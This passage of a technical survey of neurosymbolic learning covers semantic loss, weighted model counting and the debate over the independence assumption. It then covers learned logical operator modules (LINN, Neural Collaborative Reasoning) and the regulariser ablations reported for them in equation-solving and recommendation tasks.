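| Sushi | With semantic loss | 13.6 | 72.4 | 55.3 |

With semantic loss added, the networks got far more whole answers right but slightly fewer individual outputs right. The researchers chose simple networks and difficult rules to make the effect visible, so a stronger network might gain less. Even with semantic loss, 30% of the predicted paths were invalid.

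### The cost of exact counting

The number of states doubles with each extra statement, so 30 statements have about a billion states. Weighted model counting is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any logical formula. Nobody knows an efficient method that works for every rule.

Some rules have shortcuts. For "exactly one", a program can go through the statements in order and track the probability that none has been true so far and the probability that exactly one has. After "raven", these are 0.4 and 0.6. After "crow", they are 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. After "swan", the probability of exactly one is 0.54 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.2 = 0.488, as before. The number of steps is proportional to the number of statements, whereas listing the cases takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of statements.

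Knowledge compilation finds such shortcuts automatically. A compiler rewrites the rule as a circuit of AND and OR gates in which the inputs of an OR gate can never be true together and the inputs of an AND gate share no statements. Input probabilities therefore add at OR gates and multiply at AND gates. One pass through the circuit gives the probability of the rule, and a pass in the opposite direction gives the slopes for training. Both passes take time proportional to the size of the circuit, and the program needs to compile each rule only once.

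However, the circuit can become enormous. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2024) note in *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* that its size can grow exponentially in the worst case, although many practical rules contain repeated subproblems that keep it manageable. For example, according to *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026), the standard type of circuit for semantic loss can handle a 4-by-4 Sudoku board, which has 288 valid solutions, but not a 6-by-6 board, which has about 28 million. No existing compiler can handle the full 9-by-9 board.

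*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to reduce the computation. A program can sample states instead of listing them all, or compute upper and lower bounds on the probability and tighten them until time runs out. It can also train a second network to predict the result of the count. Graphics processors can evaluate a circuit faster, but they don't make it smaller.

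The approximation that needs the least computation multiplies the probabilities of the rule's parts, as the product t-norm does. The result can be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The rules of Sudoku amount to 810 statements that two particular cells differ. If every digit is equally likely in every cell, each statement has probability 8/9. Multiplying these probabilities together, and then by the number of ways to fill the board, gives about 7 × 10³⁵ valid boards. The true number is about 6.7 × 10²¹. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* found that the same approximation gives a count close to zero when the rules are encoded in the different form that circuit compilers need.

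A poor estimate of the probability can still provide useful gradients. The paper compared estimating the probability by multiplication with computing it using exact circuits and with a new approximation, APRICOT, which stores rules as chains of small matrices and compresses them as it combines them. On Sudoku boards made of handwritten digits, and on a task of judging whether all the objects in a scene differ, every method recognised close to 99% of the individual digits or objects. The multiplication estimate did much worse than APRICOT on multi-digit arithmetic (addition and multiplication) and on counting the distinct objects in a scene. APRICOT matched the exact circuits wherever exact computation was feasible.

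The paper attributes the gap to values that several parts of a rule share. In 27 + 15 = 42, the units column produces a carry of 1, which the tens column must use. If the program treats the columns as independent, it can explain the 2 in the units column with a carry of 1 and the 4 in the tens column with a carry of 0. The network then gets misleading feedback about the digits in the tens column. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and some of the gap comes from training runs that failed completely, including nearly half of the multiplication method's runs on arithmetic. But it fits the results of the two object-scene tasks, which differed even though the tasks used the same kind of pictures. Exact or near-exact counting therefore seems worth the extra computation when parts of a rule must agree on a hidden value. For other rules, the product operators may train a network just as well.

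### The independence objection

Semantic loss treats the network's outputs as independent given the input picture, although it doesn't treat the parts of a rule as independent. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* that assuming independent outputs biases networks towards overconfidence.

Take the rule that exactly one of two statements is true, with outputs p and q. Its probability is

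p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

If a network gives two labels independent probabilities p and q, the probability that exactly one is true is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. This is a weighted average of 1 − q and q, so when p is strictly between 0 and 1, it can equal 1 only if 1 − q and q are both 1, which is impossible. The loss, which is the negative log of this probability, therefore reaches zero only at (1, 0) and (0, 1). This is a problem when the input is ambiguous. If a blurred picture could equally well show a raven or a crow, the sensible answer is a 50% chance of each and no chance of both or neither. Independent outputs of 0.5 can't express this, because they also imply a 25% chance of both and a 25% chance of neither. Their loss is 0.69, and training can lower it only by moving the outputs toward one bird. If "raven" starts at 0.6 and "crow" at 0.5, following the gradient moves "raven" toward 1 and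 "crow" toward 0, even though the picture doesn't favor either.

The general result uses implicants. An implicant is a set of truth values for some of the statements that guarantees the rule, whatever the others are. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that independent outputs satisfy a rule with certainty exactly when the outputs fixed at 0 or 1 form an implicant. For the rule that a traffic light is never red and green at once, "red is off" and "green is off" are both implicants. A network with zero loss must therefore be certain that red is off or certain that green is off, even if it has no evidence about which.

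This also makes the loss harder to minimise. The loss is convex in the outputs only if the rule fixes the truth of some statements and leaves the others free, which makes it equivalent to ordinary labels. If the rule is that exactly one of two statements is true, the two solutions are isolated points, and any path between them passes through a region of higher loss. The same is true of adding handwritten digits, a standard test in the field.

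Fuzzy operators can have the same problem. On the traffic-light rule, the product and Gödel operators also require one output to be exactly 0. The Łukasiewicz OR gives no penalty when each light's output is 0.5, just as it gave none for "raven or crow", even though independent lights with those probabilities would both be on a quarter of the time.

### Is the bias real in practice?

Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, replied that the bias comes from leaving out negative examples. They represented each traffic light by a handwritten digit, with 1 for on and 0 for off. Their training data included pairs with both lights on, labelled as breaking the rule. For these pairs, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the rule fails. Networks with independent outputs learned to read the digits almost perfectly.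 When they removed the negative examples, the networks answered "both off" for every pair, including pairs with both lights on. They also said that the original argument doesn't cover semi-supervised learning, where semantic loss only supplements a loss on labels.

They also tested a network that gave one probability to each of the four combinations of lights, so its outputs didn't have to be independent. It did worse, because one permitted combination took most of the probability for every permitted input. Zombori and colleagues had predicted this "winner-take-all" effect. Each gradient step increases the ratio between the probabilities of a more likely valid answer and a less likely one, so a small random advantage at the start keeps growing.

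In a rejoinder, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) point out that the negative examples had removed the ambiguity. If a pair breaks the traffic-light rule, both digits must be 1, so the network can learn what a 1 looks like. They switched to a task in which the label indicates only whether two digits, each 0 or 1, are different. Swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 leaves every label correct, so negative examples don't help. All 20 networks with independent outputs learned to predict the labels, but 11 of them confidently read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. This is a reasoning shortcut, in which a network satisfies the rule with the wrong concepts. If a network with independent outputs instead gave each digit a 0.5 probability of being 1, to reflect the ambiguity, it would get the labels right only half the time.

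The researchers then compared output types and training losses on both tasks. "Joint" outputs give a probability to each combination of digits, while "step-by-step" outputs predict the second digit after choosing the first. The "even" loss trains the network to spread its probability equally over all combinations that fit the label. Calibration error is the gap, in percentage points, between a network's confidence and how often it is right. Every version in the table predicted at least 99.7% of the labels correctly.

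| Outputs | Loss | Traffic lights: digits right (%) | Traffic lights: calibration error | Same or different: digits right (%) | Same or different: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Semantic | 99.9 | 0.2 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Joint | Semantic | 69.3 | 29.7 | 53.6 | 45.0 |
| Joint | Even | 75.7 | 0.8 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| Step-by-step | Semantic | 99.9 | 0.1 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Step-by-step | Even | 88.8 | 15.0 | 51.0 | 10.2 |

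On the ambiguous task, no method can reliably beat 50% on the digits, so calibration matters more than accuracy. Richer outputs improve calibration there only when the loss also encourages uncertain predictions. But the even loss lowers the step-by-step network's accuracy by 11 points on the traffic lights, where the data determine the answer. Both sides are therefore partly right, because independent outputs work well when the labels and the rule together determine each statement, but can't express the uncertainty that remains when they don't.

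### Entropy terms and richer outputs

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and is zero when one option has all of it. Some researchers have added terms to semantic loss that lower entropy, and others have added terms that raise it. Ahmed and colleagues lower it only among the states that satisfy the rule, so the network concentrates its probability on one valid answer. They assume that each input contains enough evidence to identify its class. In their 2024 paper, van Krieken and colleagues tried raising entropy to preserve uncertainty. With joint outputs and a well-chosen weight, this spread the solutions across the valid distributions. With independent outputs it didn't help, and at a weight of 0.1 the network gave a 2.3% probability to the forbidden state in which both lights are on. Whether to raise or lower entropy depends on whether the input determines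 the answer, and we can't tell that from the rule alone.

Another remedy is to mix several sets of independent outputs. For the blurred bird, one set can represent "raven, not crow" and another "crow, not raven", each weighted one half. Both satisfy the rule with certainty, so the mixture has zero loss while remaining uncertain about which bird it is. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that two sets are enough to connect the separate solutions, but the number needed to cover every valid distribution can grow exponentially with the number of statements. *Neuro-symbolic learning over OWL 2 DL via consequence-based compilation to differentiable circuits* (2026) uses such a loss. It averages the weighted model counts of the sets before taking the logarithm, and adds a term that favors differences between the sets.

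Logic programming languages can achieve the same effect with an extra random statement, such as an imaginary coin toss that decides between "raven" and "crow". Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires therefore conclude that independence doesn't limit such languages. The 2025 rejoinder accepts this but notes that the standard tests use fixed programs without such additions.

*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) does not need a fixed number of sets. Its model starts with every concept hidden and reveals them gradually. At each step it treats the hidden concepts as independent, given the picture and the concepts already revealed. It might first reveal "raven" as true or false, with equal chances, and then set "crow" to the opposite. Each step is simple enough for existing counting methods, but the final answer can still contain dependencies between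 concepts. The training loss has one part for recovering hidden concepts, one for predicting the label through the rule, and one that encourages the model to cover all the concepts that fit the label.

In one test, the model estimated how hard each cell of a map was to cross, and a standard algorithm then found the easiest route. On 30-by-30 maps it found the right route 97.4% of the time. The best competing method that also sorted difficulty into fixed levels managed 80.9%, and a method that predicted difficulty as a continuous number managed 93.7%. On the addition of 15-digit numbers, where the digits don't depend on one another, the model did about as well as methods with independent outputs.

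The researchers also used three tasks in which the labels alone don't determine the correct concepts: two versions of digit addition, and predicting from dashcam pictures what a car may do. BEARS, from 2024, averages several independent networks that it trains to disagree. The concept scores are percentages of correct concepts for the digit tasks and F1 scores for driving.

| Task | Concepts: independent | Concepts: BEARS | Concepts: diffusion | Calibration error: independent | Calibration error: BEARS | Calibration error: diffusion |
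|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the digits | 42.9 | 42.9 | 71.2 | 70.6 | 37.6 | 4.6 |
| Even and odd digits | 0.3 | 0.2 | 20.3 | 82.2 | 34.5 | 2.6 |
| Driving | 10.4 | 19.3 | 18.5 | 38.9 | 16.0 | 18.9 |

Diffusion was far better calibrated on the digit tasks, but BEARS was slightly ahead on the real driving pictures. The digit results come from a version of the entropy term that needs a compiled circuit. Without a circuit, the method relies on sampling, which works only if the program can check each part of the answer separately. The method's performance depended critically on the weights of the three parts of the loss, so the designer still has to tune them for each task.

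## How can AND, OR and NOT be learned as neural modules?

The operator modules that Shi and colleagues introduced in 2019 learn the meaning of AND, OR and NOT during training, whereas soft operators and semantic loss fix it beforehand. The 2020 version, the Logic-Integrated Neural Network (LINN), keeps almost all of this design.

### The three modules

Every statement is a vector of d numbers, with d = 64 in the experiments. The AND module joins its two input vectors end to end, which gives 2d numbers, and passes them through one hidden layer:

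AND(w, v) = H₂ · ReLU(H₁ · [w, v] + b)

Here [w, v] is the joined vector, H₁ is a d × 2d table of weights, b is a list of d numbers and H₂ is a d × d table. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. OR has the same form but its own weights. NOT takes a single vector, so its H₁ is only d × d:

NOT(w) = H₂ · ReLU(H₁ · w + b)

If each vector has 64 numbers, the AND and OR modules have 12,352 weights each and the NOT module has 8,256. Each new statement adds a vector of 64 numbers but doesn't change the size of the modules.

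A small example with hand-chosen weights shows that this design can compute AND. Each vector has two numbers, and (1, 0) stands for true and (−1, 0) for false. The hidden layer computes h₁ = ReLU(w₁ + v₁ − 1), where w₁ and v₁ are the first numbers of the two inputs, and h₂, which is always 1. The output is (2h₁ − h₂, 0). If both inputs are true, h₁ is 1 and the output is (1, 0), which is true. If either input is false, h₁ is 0 and the output is (−1, 0), which is false.

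Shi and colleagues justify the design with a 1993 theorem that networks of this kind can approximate any continuous function, given enough hidden units. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

### Vectors for true and false

The program draws T, the fixed vector for "true", at random before training. The vector for "false" is F = NOT(T), so F moves during training as the NOT module changes. The truth degree of a statement is its similarity to T, and Shi and colleagues define the similarity of any two vectors as

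Sim(w, v) = σ(10 × cos(w, v)),

where σ is the sigmoid. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

| Cosine | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.99995 | 0.993 | 0.73 | 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

Without the factor of 10, the similarity could only range from 0.27 to 0.73, so a true expression whose vector pointed exactly at T would still have a loss of 0.31. The factor also makes the measure lenient, because a vector 60 degrees away from T has a truth degree of 0.993.

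### From an expression to a loss

Most neural networks perform the same sequence of calculations on every input. LINN assembles a new network for each expression, in the way that brackets determine the order of a sum. For "(a and b) or not c", the program takes these steps:

1. It passes the vectors for a and b through the AND module, which returns a vector p.
2. It passes the vector for c through the NOT module, which returns a vector q.
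3. It passes p and q through the OR module, which returns a vector e for the whole expression.
4. It computes the truth degree Sim(e, T).

Suppose that early in training the cosine between e and T is 0.1, so the truth degree is 0.73. The cross-entropy loss is 0.31 if the expression is true and 1.31 if it is false. The gradient of this loss passes back through the OR module to the AND and NOT modules, and then to the vectors for a, b and c. Gradient descent updates all of these modules and vectors but leaves T fixed.

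The expression "not a, and (b or c)" uses the same modules and vectors in a different arrangement. Each module therefore learns from every expression that contains its connective. The labels give only the truth value of whole expressions, so the program never learns directly whether a is true. The vector for a has to fit all the expressions in which a appears.

This flexibility slows training, because computers work fastest when they apply the same calculations to many examples at once. LINN fills the gaps in a batch with meaningless placeholders. A later system groups expressions with the same structure.

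### The ten regularisers

The labels alone do not make the module named AND compute conjunction, since any three functions that produce the right truth values would give an equally low loss. Shi and colleagues therefore add ten logical regularisers:

| Module | Law | In words | Penalty for each vector w |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | Negation | not true = false | Sim(NOT(w), w) |
| NOT | Double negation | not not w = w | 1 − Sim(NOT(NOT(w)), w) |
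| AND | Identity | w and true = w | 1 − Sim(AND(w, T), w) |
| AND | Annihilator | w and false = false | 1 − Sim(AND(w, F), F) |
| AND | Idempotence | w and w = w | 1 − Sim(AND(w, w), w) |
| AND | Complementation | w and not w = false | 1 − Sim(AND(w, NOT(w)), F) |
| OR | Identity | w or false = w | 1 − Sim(OR(w, F), w) |
| OR | Annihilator | w or true = true | 1 − Sim(OR(w, T), T) |
| OR | Idempotence | w or w = w | 1 − Sim(OR(w, w), w) |
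| OR | Complementation | w or not w = true | 1 − Sim(OR(w, NOT(w)), T) |

Each regulariser adds up its penalty over a set W, which contains the vectors for all the variables and for all the intermediate and final results that occur in training. In full, the regularisers for double negation and for "w and not w is false" are

r₂ = sum over w in W of [1 − Sim(NOT(NOT(w)), w)]

r₆ = sum over w in W of [1 − Sim(AND(w, NOT(w)), F)].

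For "(a and b) or not c", W contains the six vectors a, b, c, p, q and e. The negation penalty also covers T, so this one expression produces 61 penalty terms. The modules have to satisfy the laws only for vectors in W and can behave in any way elsewhere in the 64-dimensional space.

Unlike the other nine penalties, the negation penalty pushes NOT(w) away from w. This is necessary because a NOT module that returned its input unchanged would satisfy double negation perfectly. The penalty doesn't need to enforce "not true = false", which holds automatically because F is defined as NOT(T). The penalty is smallest when NOT(w) points in the opposite direction to w, which is a stronger condition than logic requires.

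The similarity measure makes the remaining penalties lenient. If NOT(NOT(w)) is at right angles to w, the double negation penalty is 0.5. If the angle is 60 degrees, the penalty is only 0.007, and training does little to reduce the angle further. A module can therefore have a very low penalty while satisfying a law only approximately.

One advantage of vectors over truth degrees is that they avoid the conflict between idempotence and non-contradiction that affects every t-norm with a continuous NOT. Suppose the vector for "raven" is at right angles to T, and NOT reverses its direction. "Raven" and "not raven" then have the same truth degree, 0.5, but different vectors, so an AND module can return the "raven" vector for "raven and raven" and F for "raven and not raven".

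However, each of the ten laws involves only one statement, combined with T, F, itself or its own negation, so none covers "a and b" for two unrelated statements. The identity and annihilator laws largely determine the result if the vector for b is close to T or F. If both vectors are far from T and F, the module can learn the result only from the labelled expressions.

### Order and wording

Conjunction is commutative and associative, but a network that receives two joined vectors can easily treat the first differently from the second. Shi and colleagues handle this by shuffling. In the 2019 version, the program randomly changes the order and grouping of statements during training, so "a or b or c" might become "(b or a) or c" one time and "b or (c or a)" another. Three statements have 12 such arrangements. The label is the same each time, so training brings the results closer together but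 does not make them identical. The 2020 paper describes shuffling inside the regularisers, where the program might compute either AND(w, T) or AND(T, w).

Distributivity ("a and (b or c)" means the same as "(a and b) or (a and c)") and De Morgan's laws have no regularisers. Shi and colleagues avoid needing regularisers for these laws by writing every expression in the same normal form, such as disjunctive normal form (an OR of ANDs). If the program always writes "not (a or b)" as "not a and not b", the modules don't need to give the two wordings the same vector.

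Converting a statement to disjunctive normal form can make it much longer. "(a or b) and (c or d)" becomes four conjunctions joined by OR, and a conjunction of ten such brackets becomes 1,024. Equivalent statements can also have different disjunctive normal forms. For example, "a" and "(a and b) or (a and not b)" are equivalent and both in disjunctive normal form, but the modules may give them different truth degrees, so learned modules can be as sensitive to wording as the product operators.

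### Why the vectors need a length penalty

Shi and colleagues found that vectors could grow explosively during training. They call this growth a trivial solution, meaning that it lowers the loss without the network learning any logic. The explanation fits another similarity measure they tried, the sigmoid of the dot product (the sum of two vectors' entry-by-entry products). If the dot product of an expression's vector with T is 0.5, the truth degree is 0.62, and making the vector ten times longer raises it to 0.993. But the measure they adopted uses the cosine, which does not depend on length, so stretching the final vector leaves the truth degree unchanged.

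Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) may offer a better explanation in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*. They studied networks that learn from unlabelled pictures by comparing vectors with the cosine. Changing a vector's length does not change any cosine, so the gradient is always at right angles to the vector. A step at right angles makes the vector longer, because the new vector is the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other two sides are the old vector and the step.

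Training also changes the direction of longer vectors more slowly. Suppose a vector starts at (1, 0), its target direction is (0, 1) and the step size is 0.1. One step takes it to (1, 0.1) and raises the cosine from 0 to about 0.1. If the vector starts at (10, 0), the gradient is a tenth as large, so one step takes it only to (10, 0.01) and raises the cosine to about 0.001, a hundredth as much. The same probably happens in LINN, but the proof covers only vectors that the program compares directly, and most of LINN's vectors pass through modules first.

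The remedy is a penalty on the squared length of every vector in W. The complete loss is

main loss + λ₁ × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀) + λ₂ × (sum of squared vector lengths) + λ₃ × (sum of squared parameters).

In their published code, Shi and colleagues' film recommendation example uses a weight of 0.000001 for the logical regularisers and 0.0001 for vector length. For artificial logic problems, they weight the logical regularisers much more heavily, at 0.01 or 0.1. Even a tiny weight can have an effect because the regularisers are sums, and a batch of 128 expressions can produce tens of thousands of terms.

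### Turning a customer's history into logic

Suppose a customer liked item 1, disliked items 2 and 3, and then liked item 4. The 2019 version turns this history into three labelled implications:

- "If item 1, then item 2" is false.
- "If item 1 and not item 2, then item 3" is false.
- "If item 1 and not item 2 and not item 3, then item 4" is true.

Ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 count as likes and lower ratings as dislikes. Each implication uses at most the ten items before the target item.

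LINN instead uses an OR of ANDs. If a customer liked A, disliked B and then liked C, the expression is

(A and C) or (not B and C) or (A and not B and C).

The formula contains three possible reasons for liking C: the customer likes A, dislikes B, or both. After training, the program can find the bracket closest to T and present it as the explanation for a recommendation. For a phone case, the explanation might be that the customer liked a phone. An irrelevant purchase, such as cat food, does no harm as long as some other bracket is close to T.

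*Neural-Symbolic Recommendation with Graph-Enhanced Information* (2023) calculates that a history of n items produces 2ⁿ − 1 brackets, or 1,023 for ten items. Its system uses De Morgan's law to shorten the expression, while LINN keeps only the brackets with a single past item. In ordinary logic, the longer brackets are redundant, since "A and not B and C" can be true only if "A and C" is true. Learned modules don't necessarily follow this rule, so a longer bracket could still affect their output.

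### Neural Collaborative Reasoning

In both versions, an item has the same vector for every customer. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Collaborative Reasoning*, gave each customer a vector too. A small network combines a customer's vector with an item's vector into an event vector, which might stand for "Ann bought a laptop". If Ann's history consists of events e₁, e₂ and e₃, and x is the event of Ann buying a laptop bag, the program has to evaluate "if e₁ and e₂ and e₃, then x". It rewrites the implication in two steps:

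not (e₁ and e₂ and e₃), or x

not e₁ or not e₂ or not e₃ or x

The first step uses the definition of "if", and the second uses De Morgan's law. The final form needs only the NOT and OR modules, so there is less to train. When ratings are available, a disliked item enters the history as "not e", so it appears in the final form as "not not e". The program keeps both negations to give the NOT module more training.

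OR accepts two vectors at a time, so the program combines the first two, then combines the result with the third, and so on. The standard history has five items, so the program uses NOT five times and OR five times. The program shuffles the history in each round of training, so it ignores the order in which Ann bought things.

The score of an expression is the cosine between its vector and T, without the sigmoid, so it ranges from −1 to 1. Chen and colleagues also use the cosine without the sigmoid in the regularisers, which makes them much stricter. If NOT(NOT(w)) is 60 degrees away from w, the penalty is 0.5 instead of 0.007. They also average each penalty over the vectors instead of summing it, so their regulariser weight of 0.1 is not comparable with the weights in LINN.

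Training compares two expressions with the same history. One ends with the item that the customer chose next, and the other with a random item that the customer has not interacted with. If their scores are s₁ and s₂, the loss is

−ln σ(10 × (s₁ − s₂)).

Scores of 0.6 for the chosen item and 0.5 for the random one give a loss of 0.31. A tie gives 0.69, and swapping the two scores gives 1.31. LINN uses a similar loss without the factor of 10. Its truth degrees can differ by at most 1, so its loss cannot fall below 0.31 per pair, even when the ranking is perfect.

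To make a recommendation, the program builds an expression for each candidate item and ranks the candidates by how close their expressions are to T. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so the right item's expression has to be closer to T than the other candidates' expressions, but it need not be close to T. The scores are therefore useful for ranking, but a high or low score does not show that the implication is true or false.

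Every event in the history happened, so "not e₁", "not e₂" and "not e₃" are all false, and "false or false or false or x" is x. Under ordinary logic, the history would therefore have no effect on the ranking. It can affect the ranking here only because event vectors carry more information than a truth value. This fits a test in which Chen and colleagues pushed the event vectors towards T or F and the rankings became worse.

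### The same modules in world models

A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will change, so that a program can try out actions in simulation before taking them. In *DMWM*, Wang, Shelim and colleagues (2025) use LINN's modules to check these predictions with expressions of the form "if this state and this action, then that next state". They argue that joining a state vector and an action vector end to end can miss how the two interact, so their AND and OR modules also multiply every number in one vector by every number in the other and pass the products through a second small network.

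Wang and colleagues keep the shuffling, the length penalty and the ten regularisers, and add four more for implication. But their program computes "if w, then v" as OR(NOT(w), v), so the new penalties repeat the four laws for OR and give them more weight. The law that "if w, then w" is true becomes "not w, or w", which is complementation, and the other three are identity, annihilator and idempotence with NOT(w) in place of w. *Dual-Mind World Models* (2025) applies LINN's modules to wireless networks, where the expressions relate users' movements and the state of the radio channel to scheduling decisions.

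## Do the learned modules become logical operators, and do the regularisers help?

Researchers use ablations to test whether the logical regularisers help, training the same system with and without them and comparing the results. A gain in accuracy does not prove that a module has become a logical operator, because a network can predict well without obeying any law of logic. Other tests measure more directly what the modules compute.

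### Equations with hidden variables

The cleanest ablation uses artificial problems. Shi and colleagues gave each of 1,000 variables a random truth value, hid the values from the network, and generated 5,000 random expressions. Each expression joined one to five brackets with OR, and each bracket joined one to five variables, some negated, with AND. The network trained on 80% of the expressions, labelled true or false, and then labelled expressions it had not seen. Shi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 with 3,000 expressions. The table shows the percentage of new expressions labelled correctly.

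| Variables | Expressions | Recurrent network | Modules alone | Modules and regularisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 64.1 | 90.6 | 97.2 |
| 20,000 | 50,000 | 69.9 | 84.0 | 88.3 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 64.9 | 83.5 | 94.4 |

The recurrent network reads an expression as a string of symbols, while the modules follow the structure set by its brackets. In the first row, this structure accounts for 26.5 points of the improvement and the regularisers for 6.5. The regularisers still remove about 70% of the errors the modules make without them.

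The gain from structure is probably overstated, because the recurrent network is a weak baseline. Short brackets are true more often than long ones, and expressions with many brackets are true more often than those with few. If the generator picks all lengths with equal probability, a predictor that ignores the variables and uses only the number and length of the brackets can be right about 71% of the time, which the recurrent network never reached. The comparison between the last two columns is more reliable, because only the regularisers differ.

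The regularisers seem to act partly as a substitute for data. In 2020, Shi and colleagues also tried 10,000 variables with 30,000 expressions, which keeps the ratio at three expressions per variable. They measured the root-mean-square error, roughly the typical distance between the predicted truth degree and the correct 0 or 1. With ten times as much data, the error of the modules alone fell from 0.388 to 0.273. With regularisers it fell only from 0.232 to 0.208, so the benefit of the regularisers shrank from 0.156 to 0.065. Each variable appears about equally often in both data sets, but the modules get ten times as much practice in the larger one. They apparently learn much of AND, OR and NOT from labels when they have enough of them. (The larger run also used a larger λ, so the comparison is not perfectly clean.)

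After training, the vectors of the variables had separated into two clusters. Labelling one cluster "true" and the other "false" recovered 95.9% of the hidden values. The case for calling the modules logical operators is strongest in this setting, because if every input is close to T or F, the laws "w and true = w" and "w and false = false" determine the truth table for AND, and the matching laws do the same for OR.

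Conventional software can also solve such equations. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that PicoSAT, a program that searches for truth values satisfying a formula, performs well when the data contain no contradictions. They argue for learned modules when the data are noisy, as in shopping histories, where two customers with the same history may want opposite things.

### Why too much regularisation hurts

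Accuracy on the equations rose with λ and then fell. Shi and colleagues attributed the fall to a loss of expressive power. The regularisers do not use the labels. If every vector is exactly T or F and the modules follow the truth tables, the logical penalty is at its minimum even when the variables have the wrong truth values. When λ is very large, the gradient comes mostly from this penalty, and the labels have little influence on the result.

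The modules' design also limits how well they can satisfy the logical laws. NOT has as many hidden units as a vector has numbers, and each unit replaces negative values with 0. Whatever its weights, NOT gives the same output for some vectors that point in different directions, so applying NOT again cannot recover the originals. Double negation can therefore hold only in part of the space. A strong penalty can push the vectors into that part, which leaves less room to tell them apart.

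This crowding would do little harm in the equations, where a variable needs only two positions, but a catalogue of films needs many more. This may be one reason the best λ was far smaller in recommendation, although Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to a recommender having to cope with conflicting histories.

### Smaller gains in recommendation

In the recommendation tests, the program ranks 101 items, the one a customer chose and 100 others picked at random. Each ranking scores 1 if the chosen item comes first, 0.63 if second, 0.5 if third and 0 if below tenth. The measure, nDCG@10, is the average score over customers. ML-100k contains 100,000 film ratings from 943 people. The other two data sets come from Amazon and have about 1.7 million ratings each. "Best rival" is the best system in the same paper that has no logic modules.

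| System | Data | Best rival | Modules alone | Modules and regularisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 version | ML-100k | 0.3700 | 0.3711 | 0.3807 |
| 2019 version | Electronics | 0.3902 | 0.4075 | 0.4113 |
| LINN (2020) | ML-100k | 0.4022 | 0.4022 | 0.4064 |
| LINN (2020) | Electronics | 0.4051 | 0.4152 | 0.4191 |
| Neural Collaborative Reasoning | ML-100k | 0.4122 | 0.4219 | 0.4240 |
| Neural Collaborative Reasoning | Movies and TV | 0.4459 | 0.4535 | 0.4670 |
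| Neural Collaborative Reasoning | Electronics | 0.3551 | 0.3649 | 0.3878 |

The papers prepared their data differently, so comparisons are mainly useful within a row. The regularisers helped in every row, but usually only slightly. LINN's gain of 0.0042 on ML-100k is equivalent to moving the right film from second place to first for about 1% of customers. This gain is only 1.4 times the combined standard error of the two averages, so chance could explain it. For Electronics, the ratio is 2.1. The regularisers also made each pass through the data take about 50% longer.

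Neural Collaborative Reasoning reports the largest ranking gain from regularisers, 0.0229 on Electronics, where they raised the score from 0.3649 to 0.3878 when the model used ratings. A version that kept the regularisers but ignored ratings, treating every purchase alike, scored 0.3604. Knowing what customers disliked therefore helped little without the regularisers. A disliked item enters the expression as "not not e", so the laws for NOT may be what makes dislikes usable. Checking this would take a run with neither ratings nor regularisers, which the paper does not include.

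The regularisers made a much bigger difference when the task was to predict a truth value. In 2019, Shi and colleagues also had their system predict whether a person would like a given item. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen liked item scores higher than a randomly chosen disliked one. The regularisers raised it from 0.722 to 0.821 on ML-100k and from 0.649 to 0.689 on Electronics. Without the regularisers, the modules did worse on ML-100k than all three standard recommenders, which scored between 0.802 and 0.817.

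Shi and colleagues point out that this task resembles the equations. When a program ranks candidates for one customer, every expression contains that customer's history, so learning which items go together is enough. Scores for customers with different histories are comparable only if "true" means much the same thing in every expression, and the regularisers encourage that.

### How far to trust the rankings

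Ranking the right item against 100 random ones can reverse the order of two systems. Suppose a shop sells 63,000 products, about as many as the Electronics data contain. Recommender A puts the right product first for half of its customers and in the middle of the list for the rest. Recommender B always puts it in 600th place. On the full list, A has an nDCG@10 of 0.5 and B has 0. But a sample of 100 random products contains, on average, about one that B ranks above the right product, so B scores about 0.73 in the sampled test, while A still scores 0.5.

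The systems in the table probably differ less sharply than A and B, but a gain of 0.004 on a sampled list doesn't guarantee a gain on the full list.

Chen and colleagues report each system's best result from five random starts, whereas Shi and colleagues report averages. The best of five results is typically about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, so reporting it favours systems whose results vary widely. Chen and colleagues did use all five runs in their significance tests. By those tests, the regularisers improved every ranking measure on all three data sets except nDCG@10 on ML-100k.

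The same paper gives two different nDCG@10 scores for LINN on ML-100k, 0.4151 and 0.4066, although it describes the second as a copy of the first. The difference is four times the regularisers' gain on that data set. Shi, Chen and Zhang co-wrote all three papers, so the ablations are not independent replications.

### Two wordings of one rule

Chen and colleagues ran two tests that show more about what the modules compute. Their standard expression for a history e₁, e₂, … and a candidate x is "not e₁, or not e₂, or …, or x". They trained a second system on the equivalent expression "not (e₁ and e₂ and …), or x", and a third on the converse, "if x, then e₁ and e₂ and …". The table shows nDCG@10.

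| Expression | ML-100k | Movies and TV | Electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| not e₁, or not e₂, or …, or x | 0.4240 | 0.4670 | 0.3878 |
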